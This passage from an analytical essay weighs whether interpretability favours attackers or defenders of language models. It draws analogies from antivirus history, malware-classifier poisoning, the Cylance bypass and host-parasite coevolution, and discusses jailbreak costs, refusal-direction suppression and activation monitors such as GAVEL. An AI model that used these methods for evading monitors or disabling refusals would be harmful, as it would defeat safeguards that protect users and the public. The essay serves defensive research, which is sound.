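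Success on the target rose quickly and then leveled off, so further searching on the surrogate barely helped. A surrogate is therefore useful to an attacker who needs answers to only some of many requests, but an attacker who needs one particular answer would usually fail, even with more searching. A commercial model would probably be harder still to attack, since Qwen3-8B ran without the filters that companies put around their models. But the experiment covers only one pair of models, and an attack designed to transfer might do better.

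The leveling off matters for interpretability because outsiders can study only the surrogate. If they are limited by the difference between the surrogate and the target, even an excellent explanation of the surrogate won't help much unless it reveals something both models share, as refusal directions might. None of these studies tested that, and the inputs that Winninger and colleagues found with interpretability hardly transferred.

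### When AI agents do the work

AISI measured the effort behind attacks in hours of expert work, but AI agents may soon do that work for much less money. If an expert costs $200 an hour, the 10-minute jailbreak cost $33 and the 7-hour one cost $1,400. If an agent could find the 7-hour jailbreak for $50, that would cancel nearly all of the increase.

AI agents can already carry out some attacks cheaply. Adversarial Cost to Exploit, a benchmark summarized by the news site AInauten, measures how much an autonomous AI attacker must spend to break into AI agents built on inexpensive models. The average was $10.21 for Claude Haiku 4.5, $1.15 for GPT-5.4 Nano, and under $1 for each of the other four. Automation made attacks cheaper, but some defenses still cost more to break than others. These figures come from a short secondhand account, and breaking into a small agent is a different task from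 finding a universal jailbreak.

Agents could also make interpretability easier to use by supplying the expertise it now requires. Attackers who don't understand the research could then have agents analyze open-weight models they download, and developers could have agents analyze their own models before release.

Defenders could use agents to write and label the examples used to train probes. Going from 1,000 labels to 10,000 would cost $9,000 at a dollar per label, or $90 at a cent. By Wu and Wei's formula, the added labels would more than halve a probe's error on a 7-billion-parameter model, but going on to a million labels would cut the remaining error by less than a third. Cheap labels let more developers afford an accurate probe, but they can't make probes much more accurate than today's best.

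Timm and colleagues point out that developers could use an automated attack system like theirs to produce millions of examples for training safeguards. They also recommend probes as one layer of defense, and these could be trained on the same examples. Gleave seems to have become less pessimistic about defense since 2024, since The Cognitive Revolution describes him as pessimistic "until recently".

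If automation cuts costs tenfold for both attackers and defenders, the offense-defense balance doesn't change, but total harm may still grow. Anyone with $100 can then afford an attack that used to cost $1,000, including people who could never have carried it out themselves. Developers gain only if they use the savings to find and repair more weaknesses before attackers find them.

Testers may not have enough time to study a model before its release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some now get days instead of weeks, and that thorough security tests are becoming too expensive because they use so much compute. If agents let testers run ten times as many tests a day, but the time available shrinks from four weeks to three days, they will run about as many tests as before.

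## What computer viruses and antivirus software show

The experiments on language models cover only a few years, while virus writers and antivirus researchers have competed for more than forty. For much of that time, each side could study the other's work. Antivirus researchers took apart the viruses they caught, and virus writers could buy antivirus programs and test their viruses on them.

### Why no detector is perfect

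A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that virus detection is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can correctly classify every program as a virus or not. If a perfect detector D existed, someone could write a program that contains D, runs D on itself, and then does nothing if D classifies it as a virus but infects other programs if D doesn't. D would be wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector can't exist.

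Watching what a program does instead of reading its code doesn't make perfect detection possible. By Cohen's definition, a compiler, which turns source code into a working program, is a virus because it can produce a new version of itself. It does so only when given certain inputs, so judging its behavior perfectly would require judging those inputs perfectly.

The proof doesn't rule out useful detectors that make some mistakes. Cohen pointed out that for any particular virus there is a detector that can catch it, and for any particular detector there is a virus that can get past it. He expected viruses and defenses to coexist, and thought attackers and defenders would both do better with a variety of methods than with a single one.

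He also foresaw that attackers would adapt. A defender could raise an alarm when suspicious activity passes a threshold, but an attacker who knew the threshold could keep the virus below it. The virus might then have to spread more slowly, so even a detector that attackers evade would help the defender somewhat. A probe that attackers evade may also help if the jailbreaks that get past it produce less useful answers.

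### From signatures to emulators

*Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997), written by an engineer at the antivirus company Symantec, describes the next stage from the defenders' side. By November 1996, virus writers had produced more than 10,000 viruses for DOS, the operating system of early PCs. Nachenberg argues that viruses grew more sophisticated at least partly because improvements in antivirus software pushed virus writers to find new ways of hiding them.

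The first viruses made identical copies of themselves. Researchers picked out a sequence of bytes, called a signature, that appeared in every copy of a virus and nowhere else, and antivirus programs searched files for it. Searching whole files for hundreds of signatures was slow. Researchers noticed that most viruses were small and sat at the beginning or end of a file, so scanners could find the vast majority by checking less than 8 kilobytes of each program.

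Virus writers responded with encrypted viruses, which scrambled most of their code differently in each copy. Every copy still needed the same short routine to unscramble the code, so antivirus programs searched for that routine instead. Because such short signatures caused more false alarms, scanners also tried to decrypt the code and examine it directly. This often worked because many viruses used simple encryption.

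Polymorphic viruses generated a new unscrambling routine for each copy, removing the last part that had stayed the same. Some could produce "billions of billions of billions" of versions. Researchers had to write a separate detection program for each of the more complex viruses. These programs took skill to write, slowed the scanner and caused false alarms.

To detect polymorphic viruses, antivirus developers ran each suspicious program in an emulator, a simulated computer where it could do no damage. A polymorphic virus has to unscramble itself before it can do anything else, and once it had done so, the scanner could search for an ordinary signature.

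| Type of virus | What stayed the same in every copy | How scanners found it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | All of its code | Signature |
| Encrypted | The unscrambling routine | Signature of the routine |
| Polymorphic | The main code, once unscrambled | Emulator, then signature |

Emulation shifted the offense-defense balance in defenders' favor, as well as improving the detection rate. Virus writers often spent weeks or months on an elaborate polymorphic virus. Researchers used to need days or months to add detection for a new one, but with an emulator they needed only minutes or hours. If a virus took 200 hours to write and researchers took 100 hours to add detection for it, the attacker spent two hours for every hour the defender spent. Cutting the defender's time to 2 hours would raise that ratio to 100 to 1.

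The gain was temporary. A scanner that ran every program for five minutes would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but few users would wait that long, and one that stopped too early would miss some. Nachenberg also warned that emulators couldn't detect certain classes of polymorphic virus, and that these might be no harder to write than existing ones.

Emulators succeeded where earlier scanners had failed because a polymorphic virus has to unscramble itself to run. Defenses that read a model's activations depend on similar reasoning, since a model presumably has to represent harmful content in order to produce it. But researchers have only observed that harmful answers come with particular patterns of activations, not shown that they must. Zou and colleagues expected their circuit breakers to work against any attack for a similar reason, and other researchers broke them within about a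 month.

### Malware detectors that learn

Antivirus companies later added detectors that learn from examples. Attacks on these detectors are the closest precedent for interpretability-guided attacks, because researchers found weaknesses in the detectors by using explanations of what the detectors had learned.

Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, studied MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes and estimates whether it is malicious. They used a technique called integrated gradients, which divides the credit for a network's output among the parts of its input. The credit for part i is

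IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

f is the network's output, x is the input and x′ is a blank input for comparison. As α goes from 0 to 1, the blank turns into the real input, and the integral averages how strongly part i affects the output along the way. Suppose f multiplies two numbers, the input is (2, 3) and the blank is (0, 0). The first number's effect averages 1.5, so its credit is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The second's averages 1, so its credit is 3 × 1 = 3. The credits add up to the output, 6.

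The neural network MalConv relied more on file headers, which describe a program to the operating system, than on the sections where malicious code is usually found. The headers it relied on included an old one that modern versions of Windows almost entirely ignore. Small changes to that header alone made the network classify 52 of 60 malicious programs as harmless.

Other researchers had already fooled MalConv without such an explanation, so the explanation led to an attack that changed fewer bytes. Demetrio and colleagues add that a human expert would spot their changes and that developers could easily patch the weakness. The finding seems more valuable to developers than to attackers, because MalConv's good accuracy on ordinary tests had not revealed that it relied on irrelevant bytes.

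Explanations helped attackers more in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020), which studied detectors trained on files from services that accept programs from anyone. An attacker can submit harmless programs that carry a hidden mark, so that the detector learns to treat the mark as a sign that a program is harmless and later passes malware that carries it. The researchers used explanations of the detector's decisions to choose the mark.

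Poisoning 1 percent of the training data cut the share of marked malware that one detector caught from 100 percent to less than 3 percent when the attacker could alter any feature of a file. The detector's accuracy on other files hardly changed. Severi and colleagues then allowed only changes that their software could make to real Windows programs, and tested whether a filter could remove the poisoned files before training. The table compares a conspicuous version of the attack with the stealthiest one.

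| Detector | Attack | Marked malware caught | Caught after filtering | Poisoned files removed, out of 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | Conspicuous | 56% | 99% | 6,000 |
| Decision trees | Stealthy | 83% | 84% | 204 |
| Neural network | Conspicuous | 41% | 100% | 6,000 |
| Neural network | Stealthy | 85% | 80% | 175 |

The filter completely defeated the conspicuous attack and hardly affected the stealthy one. But the stealthy attack did much less damage, since the detectors still caught more than 80 percent of the marked malware. Another filter raised the neural network's detection rate for marked malware to 97 percent but discarded 45,000 harmless files, 15 percent of the harmless training data.

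The successful filter used only the detector's 32 most important features. When it used all the features, it found about 1 percent of the poisoned files. The repair therefore required knowing which features mattered, and that knowledge was also useful for the attack.

Surrogates also worked better against malware detectors than in the experiments on language models. When Severi and colleagues chose the mark by explaining one detector and then attacked another, the share of marked malware that the second detector caught fell by about 82 percentage points, again with no limits on which features they could alter. Both detectors used the same list of features, so a mark that misled one was likely to mislead the other. This suggests that attacks prepared on one language model will transfer better to others if developers build their models or monitors from the same parts.

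### A product under attack

In July 2019, two researchers from the company Skylight Cyber analyzed a commercial antivirus program from Cylance that used a neural network, and found that the network had a strong bias toward a particular video game. When they altered malware to exploit this bias, the program classified it as harmless. The AI Incident Database quotes their reasoning that anyone who could "truly understand how a certain model works" might be able to fool it consistently.

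The researchers took about a week to develop the bypass and write the blog post announcing it, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. They reported that it worked on close to 90 percent of 384 malicious files. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported rate as about 85 percent and Cylance's estimate as 50 percent. The center judged that attackers would need little effort or skill even at the lower rate. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) replied that the bypass was not universal because it affected only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances.

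The researchers published on July 18 without telling Cylance first. By July 21, the company had a patch, which its customers' computers installed automatically. The patch added checks for tampering, made the network more likely to flag files in which certain features were unusually prominent, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

Cylance's three-day repair stopped the published attack, but the CERT Coordination Center thought that the remaining features would "almost certainly" allow similar ones. It also expected the researchers' method to reveal weaknesses in other companies' products. The repair therefore removed one example of a type of weakness that the researchers had exposed with a week of analysis. The center advised customers not to rely on a single detector, and developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

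### Shared rules for activations

Another advantage of signatures was that defenders could share them. Security teams still exchange detection rules through tools such as Snort and YARA, so one team's discovery can protect many others. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this for language models, with rules about activations instead of bytes.

GAVEL breaks a model's behavior into "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, building trust or dealing with payment details. A small classifier reads the model's activations and estimates which elements are present at each token, and rules combine these estimates. The rule for phishing, for example, requires that the model is creating content and either telling someone to click on something, telling them to hand something over, or dealing with personal information. The examples that define each element are ordinary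 text, so companies can exchange them and train classifiers for their own models without revealing any weights.

Rozenfeld and colleagues wrote rules for nine kinds of misuse and tested them on Mistral-7B with artificial conversations, including harmless ones on closely related subjects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on harmful conversations and on harmless ones.

| Monitor | Balanced accuracy | False alarms |
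|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, which reads text | 93% | 3% |
| Activation classifier for whole categories | 92% | 7% |
| GAVEL | 96% | under 1% |

Dividing misuse into elements helped mainly by preventing false alarms. The rules also worked in Spanish and Mandarin, although the examples were in English. Running GAVEL slowed the model by less than 1 percent. In a test with disguised conversations, GAVEL caught more than 85 percent in every category, while GPT-4, which read the text, caught 12 percent in its worst category.

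However, GAVEL raised false alarms on 8.8 percent of one collection of ordinary conversations and 0.8 percent of another. The higher rate would mean 88,000 false alarms per million conversations. By comparison, Anthropic's latest classifiers blocked 500 exchanges per million in their trial. Some of GAVEL's rules are very broad. Its election propaganda rule applies whenever a model creates content about electoral politics, which would include a harmless school essay.

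Attackers can also read shared rules. Using the same logic as the emulator, Rozenfeld and colleagues argue that avoiding the elements would be hard without spoiling the misuse, since a scam that depends on threats can't work without them. But they leave attacks on the elements to future work. In July, SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) described GAVEL as still a research project. If companies adopt it, closed models stand to gain more than open-weight ones, because attackers would know what a closed model's monitor looks for but couldn't see how its classifier responds to their inputs.

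### Do flaws run out?

Finding and fixing flaws helps defenders in the long run only if it eventually leaves fewer for attackers to find. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, examined public records of software flaws and couldn't rule out that people keep finding them in a given program at a constant rate for years. If so, attackers have about as many flaws to exploit after each repair as they had before.

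Ozment and Schechter responded in *Milk or Wine* with a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first. They traced 140 flaws reported over 7.5 years to the version in which each first appeared. Of these, 87 were already in the code at the start of that period. The table divides their counts into three 2.5-year periods.

| Period | Flaws in the original code | Flaws in later code | Total |
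|---|---|---|---|
| First | 39 | 12 | 51 |
| Second | 33 | 23 | 56 |
| Third | 15 | 18 | 33 |

Reports of original flaws fell by more than half, but slowly. The median original flaw lasted at least 2.6 years, even though the system's developers were looking for flaws. New code kept adding flaws, and in the last period these outnumbered the original ones. Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how hard people were searching, so reports might have fallen partly because people searched less.

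Later evidence supports this. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and added nine years of Firefox. Both became more secure with age, although today's developers don't necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. Old flaws seem to run out if developers keep working on the same code for long enough.

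OpenBSD is a favorable case for defenders because much of its code stays the same. At least 61 percent of the lines in the last version Ozment and Schechter studied had not changed since the first. When an AI company replaces a model with one trained from scratch, none of the old weights remain. Repairs carry over only if the company trains the new model on the same attacks or has found a cause that both models share; otherwise, the search for flaws starts again.

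### Whether attackers find the same flaws

Fixing a flaw also does little good if attackers would never have found it. RAND's *The Life and Times of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Their Exploits* reports that flaws known only to a private group stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years. A quarter became public within about 1.5 years, and another quarter stayed secret for more than 9.5 years. According to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, outsiders discovered about 5.7 percent of the flaws in a given stockpile within a year. An industry source told Motherboard that the average lifetime was closer to one year.

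Rescorla shows why the rate of rediscovery matters. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw and can either report it or keep quiet. Reporting it reduces the expected harm from break-ins only if

p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public

where p is the chance that an attacker will find the flaw independently. C_private is the harm the attacker would do in secret, and C_public is the harm that follows once everyone knows about the flaw but many people haven't installed the repair. If p is 5.7 percent, secret attacks would have to do more than 16 times as much harm as public ones to justify reporting the flaw. If the same yearly rate held for seven years, p would be about 34 percent, and secret attacks would have to do about twice as much harm.

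Rediscovery may be more common than RAND estimated. In a mailing-list discussion, a critic told Rescorla (2004) that in his experience different people tend to find the same bugs, and Rescorla agreed that the question needed more study. Published interpretability methods could make rediscovery more likely, since people who use the same method on the same model will often find the same weakness. The refusal direction is an extreme example, because anyone who follows the published procedure on an open-weight model will find it.

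The inequality also depends on how fast repairs reach users. The owner of a closed model can often repair it before news of a flaw spreads, so C_public is close to zero and reporting the flaw is almost always worthwhile. For downloaded weights, C_public may stay high indefinitely. RAND calls flaws "zombies" if they no longer work on a program's latest version but still work on older ones, and a weakness in a superseded open-weight model is similar.

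### Patches inform both sides

Software makers usually announce a flaw and release the patch at the same time, which tells attackers where to look. According to Rescorla, attacks by the general public begin then, while many computers remain vulnerable for months. He cites earlier research finding that total attacks grow roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure. By that rule, half of the first year's attacks come in the first three months, so people who install a patch late miss much of its benefit.

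The same research found that break-ins are fairly rare when only a description of a flaw is available, but increase dramatically once tools exist to exploit it. If AI agents can write such tools soon after a patch appears, defenders will have less time to install it. Heavy attacks also make defenders hurry. Rescorla notes that people installed patches faster when Code Red, a program that spread by itself between computers, was exploiting a flaw.

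An AI company reveals less by repairing a closed model than by releasing a repaired open-weight model. Outsiders notice only that certain requests to the closed model have stopped working, but anyone can compare the open-weight model's new weights with the old ones. Shone and Dunlap made such a comparison when they restored suppressed answers by returning a few dozen neurons to an earlier state.

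### Better detection or safer platforms

Detection and restrictions on programs have both helped protect computer users from viruses. DOS let any program alter any other, so one infected program could spread a virus through the whole machine. Later operating systems restricted what each program could change, so even an undetected virus could do less damage.

Cohen (1984) had argued for restrictions of this kind from the beginning. Because perfect detection is impossible, he looked for systems that viruses couldn't overrun, and concluded that the only practical ones would limit what users and programs share and how far shared information can travel. OpenBSD's developers made a similar choice when they added protections that limited the damage from flaws without removing them. Ozment and Schechter's counts leave out this benefit, so they probably understate how much safer the system became.

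New platforms also create opportunities for attackers. In a later talk, *Computer Virus-AntiVirus Co-evolution*, Nachenberg named new platforms and pressure from better antivirus software as the two main sources of new threats. Popular systems attracted virus writers, who could exploit their new features.

Restrictions and automatic updates probably gave defenders a more lasting advantage than detectors did, though the evidence doesn't show exactly how much each contributed. Each new detector gave virus writers something to work around, while permissions limited the damage from viruses that no detector recognized. Automatic updates also made other defenses more effective. Cylance's three-day repair would have protected far fewer customers if they had needed to install it by hand.

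For AI models, the equivalent would be to limit what a successful jailbreak can achieve. A company can restrict which files and accounts an AI agent can reach, require a person to approve risky actions, and suspend users who keep setting off alarms. None of these measures depends on understanding the model, though interpretability could make them more precise, for example by showing when an agent needs closer supervision. Even an attacker who knows everything about the agent's activations can't make it open a file it has no permission to read.

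### Where the analogy fails

Permissions work against malware because a virus has to act on a computer to do harm. If the danger is information, such as instructions for making a weapon, the harm happens after the answer has left the system. A company can hold back an answer while it checks the model's activations, much as an emulator holds back a suspicious program. Once the company releases the answer, no permission can limit what the reader does with it.

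Programmers can also trace many software flaws to specific lines, replace those lines, and test that the old attack no longer works. A neural network has no faulty line to replace, and further training changes many weights at once. Extra safety training on one Qwen3 model made it more resistant to one attack but less resistant to another. Understanding a weakness therefore helps defenders less in repairing a neural network than in repairing ordinary software, although an attacker may need only that understanding.

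Antivirus companies also had the advantage that the people who ran their software wanted it to work. Developers of open-weight models lack this advantage, so the history of antivirus software is a better guide to closed models than to open ones, because the owners of closed models want the defenses to stay on.

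## What coevolution in nature and simulation shows

Nachenberg described the contest between virus writers and antivirus researchers as coevolution, a biologist's term for two species that each evolve in response to the other. Biologists who study hosts and parasites can revive both from earlier stages of a contest and make them compete again to find out whether either has really gained on the other. This method is rare in AI security.

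### Running to stay in place

In 1973, the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed what he called a new evolutionary law, that extinction rates stay constant over very long periods. According to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*, he had studied how long 25,000 groups of organisms lasted in the fossil record. If one group in ten dies out every million years, for example, a group that has already lasted 50 million years still has a one in ten chance of dying out in the next million, even though natural selection has been adapting its members.

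Van Valen's explanation was that a species' enemies and competitors keep adapting too. He named this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice she must run as fast as she can just to stay where she is. Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Running with the Red Queen*, report that other researchers have questioned the fossil evidence, but that studies of living species support the idea that enemies drive each other's evolution. If attacks on AI models follow this pattern, attacks and defenses could both become far more sophisticated without changing who is ahead.

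Dawkins and Krebs (1979) argued in *Arms races between and within species* that one side could gain an advantage by being under stronger selection, because it may then evolve faster. They called this the life-dinner principle, after a fable of Aesop's that Wiktionary's *life-dinner principle* quotes from their paper. In the fable, the rabbit outruns the fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. A rabbit that loses leaves no more offspring, but a fox that loses can hunt again, so slow rabbits disappear from the population faster than slow foxes do.

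The attacker sometimes loses more from defeat than the defender does. The website Frozen Evolution applies the life-dinner principle to parasites, which may lose everything if they fail to infect a host, while an infected host usually just has fewer offspring. Rarity can also help an attacker. *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, by McLean, Herberstein and Kokko, weighs the life-dinner principle against the rare-enemy principle, which holds that prey evolve little defense against a predator they seldom meet.

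The life-dinner principle seems to favor defenders of AI models less than it favors prey. A failed jailbreak wastes a few minutes of an attacker's time, while a successful one can ruin a developer's reputation, so the developer has more to lose. But a rabbit that is caught suffers the whole loss itself, whereas most victims of a seriously harmful jailbreak neither attack nor defend the model. Their losses hurt the developer only if customers, courts or regulators hold it responsible.

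### Escalation and cycling

In an escalating arms race, each side does better by having more of some trait than its opponent, so new attacks and defenses beat the other side's old ones. Brockhurst and colleagues give the example of camellias and the weevils that bore into their fruit, where thicker fruit walls go with longer snouts.

Fluctuating selection instead depends on which parasites match which hosts. Suppose hosts come in types A and B, and parasites in types a and b, where a can infect only A and b can infect only B. If 80 percent of hosts are A, a type-a parasite can infect 80 percent of the hosts it meets and a type-b parasite only 20 percent, so type a spreads. Type-A hosts then suffer more infections, and B becomes the more common host. That helps type b spread, which gives type-A hosts the advantage again. Because this cycle repeats, old defenses become useful again.

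Brockhurst and colleagues describe a third pattern called a chase, in which hosts keep evolving new traits and parasites evolve to keep up. Polymorphic computer viruses, which looked different in every copy, forced antivirus researchers into a similar chase.

Whether the contest escalates or cycles affects what an AI developer should do with old safeguards. If it escalates, a safeguard that today's attackers have defeated is of little further use. An old safeguard may become useful again if the contest cycles, because attackers may return to a method that it stopped.

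### The time-shift test

Biologists tell these patterns apart with a time-shift test. They take one side from a single point in time and expose it to opponents from its past, present and future, as *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* explains. The two tables below use invented attack success rates to show how this would look for attacks on a defense over three years. The first table shows a contest that escalates.

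| | Year 1 defense | Year 2 defense | Year 3 defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 attackers | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Year 2 attackers | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Year 3 attackers | 90% | 75% | 50% |

In the second, it cycles.

| | Year 1 defense | Year 2 defense | Year 3 defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 attackers | 50% | 20% | 45% |
| Year 2 attackers | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Year 3 attackers | 45% | 20% | 50% |

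In both tables, attackers succeed half the time against the defense of their own year, so that measure alone would suggest that nothing had changed. The tables differ in the year 2 column. Under escalation, success rises steadily with later attackers, from 25 to 50 to 75 percent. Under cycling, it peaks with attackers of the same year and is lower on either side. *Phage-driven coevolution reveals trade-off between antibiotic and phage resistance in Salmonella anatum* uses the same two signatures, a steady rise for an arms race and a peak or dip for fluctuating selection. In a chase, the 45 percent in the corners of the cycling table would be much lower, because old attacks wouldn't start working again.

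The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows which side is gaining. If its values fell from 50 to 40 to 30 percent, defenders would be gaining, whatever the pattern in the other cells.

### Bacteria and water fleas

Bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect them, suit this test because they evolve quickly and researchers can freeze samples along the way. In one experiment, bacteria were most resistant to the original phages and least resistant to phages from 15 bacterial generations later, as expected from escalation.

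Buckling and Rainey (2002) let the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* evolve together with a phage. According to *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?*, the bacteria became resistant to a wider range of phages, and the phages became able to infect a wider range of bacteria. Several later studies of this pair found the same result.

Hall and colleagues (2011), in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, found that the arms race between bacteria and phages slowed over time while fluctuating selection continued. The experiment lasted sixty rounds, according to the review *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*. Average resistance and infectivity leveled off at intermediate values, although some populations contained bacteria that resisted every phage and phages that could infect every bacterium. Hall and colleagues attribute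 the slowdown to the growing drawbacks of being effective against every opponent.

AI developers also have a universal defense against jailbreaks, which is to make the model refuse every request, but that would make it useless. The slowdown also suggests that short records can mislead. The review reports that brief experiments often show an arms race, while longer ones often show a shift to fluctuating selection. Researchers have been attacking chat models for only a few years, so any escalation they have seen might be an early phase.

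Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues (2007), in *Host–parasite 'Red Queen' dynamics archived in pond sediment*, studied a natural population of water fleas and a bacterium that sterilizes them. Both species leave dormant stages in the mud of their Belgian pond. The researchers cut two cores of this mud into layers, each covering about two to four years, and revived fleas and parasites up to 39 years old. They then exposed the fleas from each layer to parasites from the layer below, the same layer and the layer above.

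Parasites from the same layer infected 65 percent of the fleas on average, compared with 55 percent for parasites from the past and 57 percent for parasites from the future. Fluctuating selection predicts this peak. The evidence is fairly modest, because the overall effect was only just statistically significant (P = 0.05) and was not significant in one of the two experiments.

The thickness of the layers also affected the result. In the researchers' computer model, parasites from a host's near future were the most infective when the model compared single generations. When it averaged over about as many generations as a layer contains, parasites from the host's own time were the most infective. Averaging over more generations made the differences between periods smaller. Yearly snapshots of an AI defense that its developer repairs every few weeks could hide a cycle in the same way.

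Over the decades, infectivity showed no net change, but the parasite produced more spores and reduced the fleas' fertility further. Attacks on AI models could likewise become more harmful without succeeding more often. If jailbreaks keep working on the same share of requests while models become more capable, each success can do more damage.

### Snakes that outran the poison

Sometimes one side of an arms race gets far ahead of the other. Newts on the west coast of North America carry tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks nerve and muscle signals, and some have enough to kill 10 to 20 people. Garter snakes eat them in places where the snakes have evolved resistance. *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution* (Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie, 2008) compared 383 newts with earlier measurements of 2,449 snakes from the same 28 places. For each place, it estimated how much a snake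 would slow down after eating a local newt.

A place counted as mismatched if every newt there would leave the snakes with more than 85 percent of their normal speed, or with less than 15 percent. The snakes were ahead in all ten mismatched places. This goes against the life-dinner principle, which would favor the newts, although the snakes also risk their lives by eating such deadly prey.

In six of the ten places, the newts had little or no poison and the snakes had only the slight resistance of their ancestors, so the arms race had probably never begun. The other four, all in California, had fairly to highly toxic newts and the most resistant snakes known, and the snakes there seem to have escaped after an arms race. Because the populations are related, Hanifin and colleagues think this happened only once or twice.

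In at least one of these populations, the extreme resistance comes from a change to a single amino acid in the protein that the poison attacks. The newts' whole defense depended on one target, so one mutation could defeat it. Newts elsewhere are even more toxic, which suggests the Californian newts hadn't reached a physical limit. But once the snakes can eat every newt unharmed, a slightly more toxic newt is no more likely to survive than any other, so selection by snakes no longer favors more poison.

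Suppressing a refusal direction resembles this mutation because it disables the defense's mechanism instead of overpowering it. More refusal training of the same kind might therefore help as little as more poison would. But developers can also change the mechanism, as they did with the Llama model they trained to resist this attack.

### Sorting programs and their parasites

In *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, Hillis (1990) showed that coevolution can also improve a computer program. The programs were sorting networks, which put numbers in order through a fixed series of comparisons, swapping any two that are in the wrong order. A network can sort three numbers by comparing the first two, then the last two, then the first two again. Without the third comparison, it still sorts four of the six possible orders, including 1, 3, 2, so a test with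 that order would miss the fault. A test with 3, 2, 1 would reveal it, because the network would return 2, 1, 3.

Hillis wanted networks that could sort 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible. People had reduced the number of comparisons from 65 in 1962 to 60 in 1969. Hillis started 65,536 networks with the first 32 comparisons of known solutions and let the remaining comparisons evolve for up to 5,000 generations. The networks that sorted the most test cases produced the next generation. The best evolved network needed 65 comparisons.

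The population kept getting stuck on decent networks that had to get worse before they could get better. Most of the tests had also become so easy that they no longer distinguished good networks from better ones. Hillis then let the tests evolve as well. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test cases, scored by how many of them the local network failed. When many networks shared a flaw, tests that exposed it spread, and the flawed networks lost their advantage. The best result fell to 61 comparisons, one more than the human record.

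Adversarial training of AI models works on the same principle, since the attacks improve along with the defense. But an opponent can be too strong to learn from. If every test defeats every network, the scores can't show which network is better. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) calls this problem disengagement, and its results suggest that less severe parasites can produce better sorting networks. When adaptive attacks defeat nearly every defense, developers face a similar problem unless they use a finer measure, such as the number of attempts an attack needs.

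### What gives one side a lead

The side with the shorter generation time can respond more often. The pond's parasites tracked common types of water flea within a few years, or roughly 10 to 20 flea generations. Someone attacking an AI model can try hundreds of variations in a day, while retraining a large model can take months. Defenders therefore need a part they can change quickly, such as a probe or a small classifier.

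How long escalation can continue depends on how much resistance burdens the defender. The same bacteria and phages that have arms races in rich laboratory broth always show fluctuating selection in nutrient-poor soil, where resistance reduces fitness more, according to Brockhurst and colleagues. Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, also found that more nutrients reduce fluctuating selection. For a company, the burden is computation and wrongly refused requests. Probes greatly reduced the computation needed to run Anthropic's classifiers, so interpretability might let a company keep old defenses that it would otherwise drop. It would help less if false alarms were the main burden.

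Variety among defenders limits what an attacker gains from one success. Parasites do best against common types of host, and sexual reproduction keeps producing rare ones. According to *Sex as a strategy against rapidly evolving parasites*, this is the leading explanation of why sex is so widespread even though it is much less efficient than reproducing alone. If four equally common defenses each need a different attack, one attack works on 25 percent of targets instead of all of them. Chat models are less varied than you would expect from how many there are, because so many of them have a refusal direction.

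The outcome also depends on whether one defense covers many attacks. *Rapid evolution of a large structural polymorphism during a bacterial epidemic* reports that each line of water fleas is either completely resistant or completely susceptible to a given strain of the parasite, so no line is safe from every strain and the contest can cycle. Bacteria can evolve broader resistance, which favors escalation as long as the resistance doesn't harm them too much. A probe that detects harm in any disguise would be a similarly broad defense. But relying on one broad defense reduces variety, and a probe that every company shared could fail everywhere at once.

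### A time-shift test for AI

An equivalent test for AI would need preserved defenses and attackers. The defenses are easier to preserve, since anyone can keep an old open-weight model and a company can keep old versions of its classifiers. Human testers can't forget what they have learned over the years, so the attackers would have to be programs, such as AI agents trained only on material from before a certain date and given the attack tools of that time.

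Each attacker would need to be allowed to adapt to every defense, using only what was known in the attacker's year. Otherwise, the test would compare old lists of jailbreaks rather than the attackers themselves. All nine pairings would need the same harmful requests, budget and judge. The defenses should also protect the same underlying model, because a difference between models could be mistaken for a difference between defenses.

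Parts of such a table already exist. Young used the same methods to attack older and newer models, which fills in part of one row. Anthropic's paid testers attacked each version of its classifiers while it was new, which roughly fills in the diagonal. The experiments with retrained Go programs come closest, because the final defender was tested against adversaries from every earlier round. It had trouble only with the newest, which fits escalation or a chase better than cycling.

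To isolate the effect of interpretability, researchers would have to fill in the table several times, giving each year's methods to neither side, one side, or both. If attack success along the diagonal fell faster when both sides had the methods than when neither did, interpretability would be helping defenders more.

### What engineers can do and evolution can't

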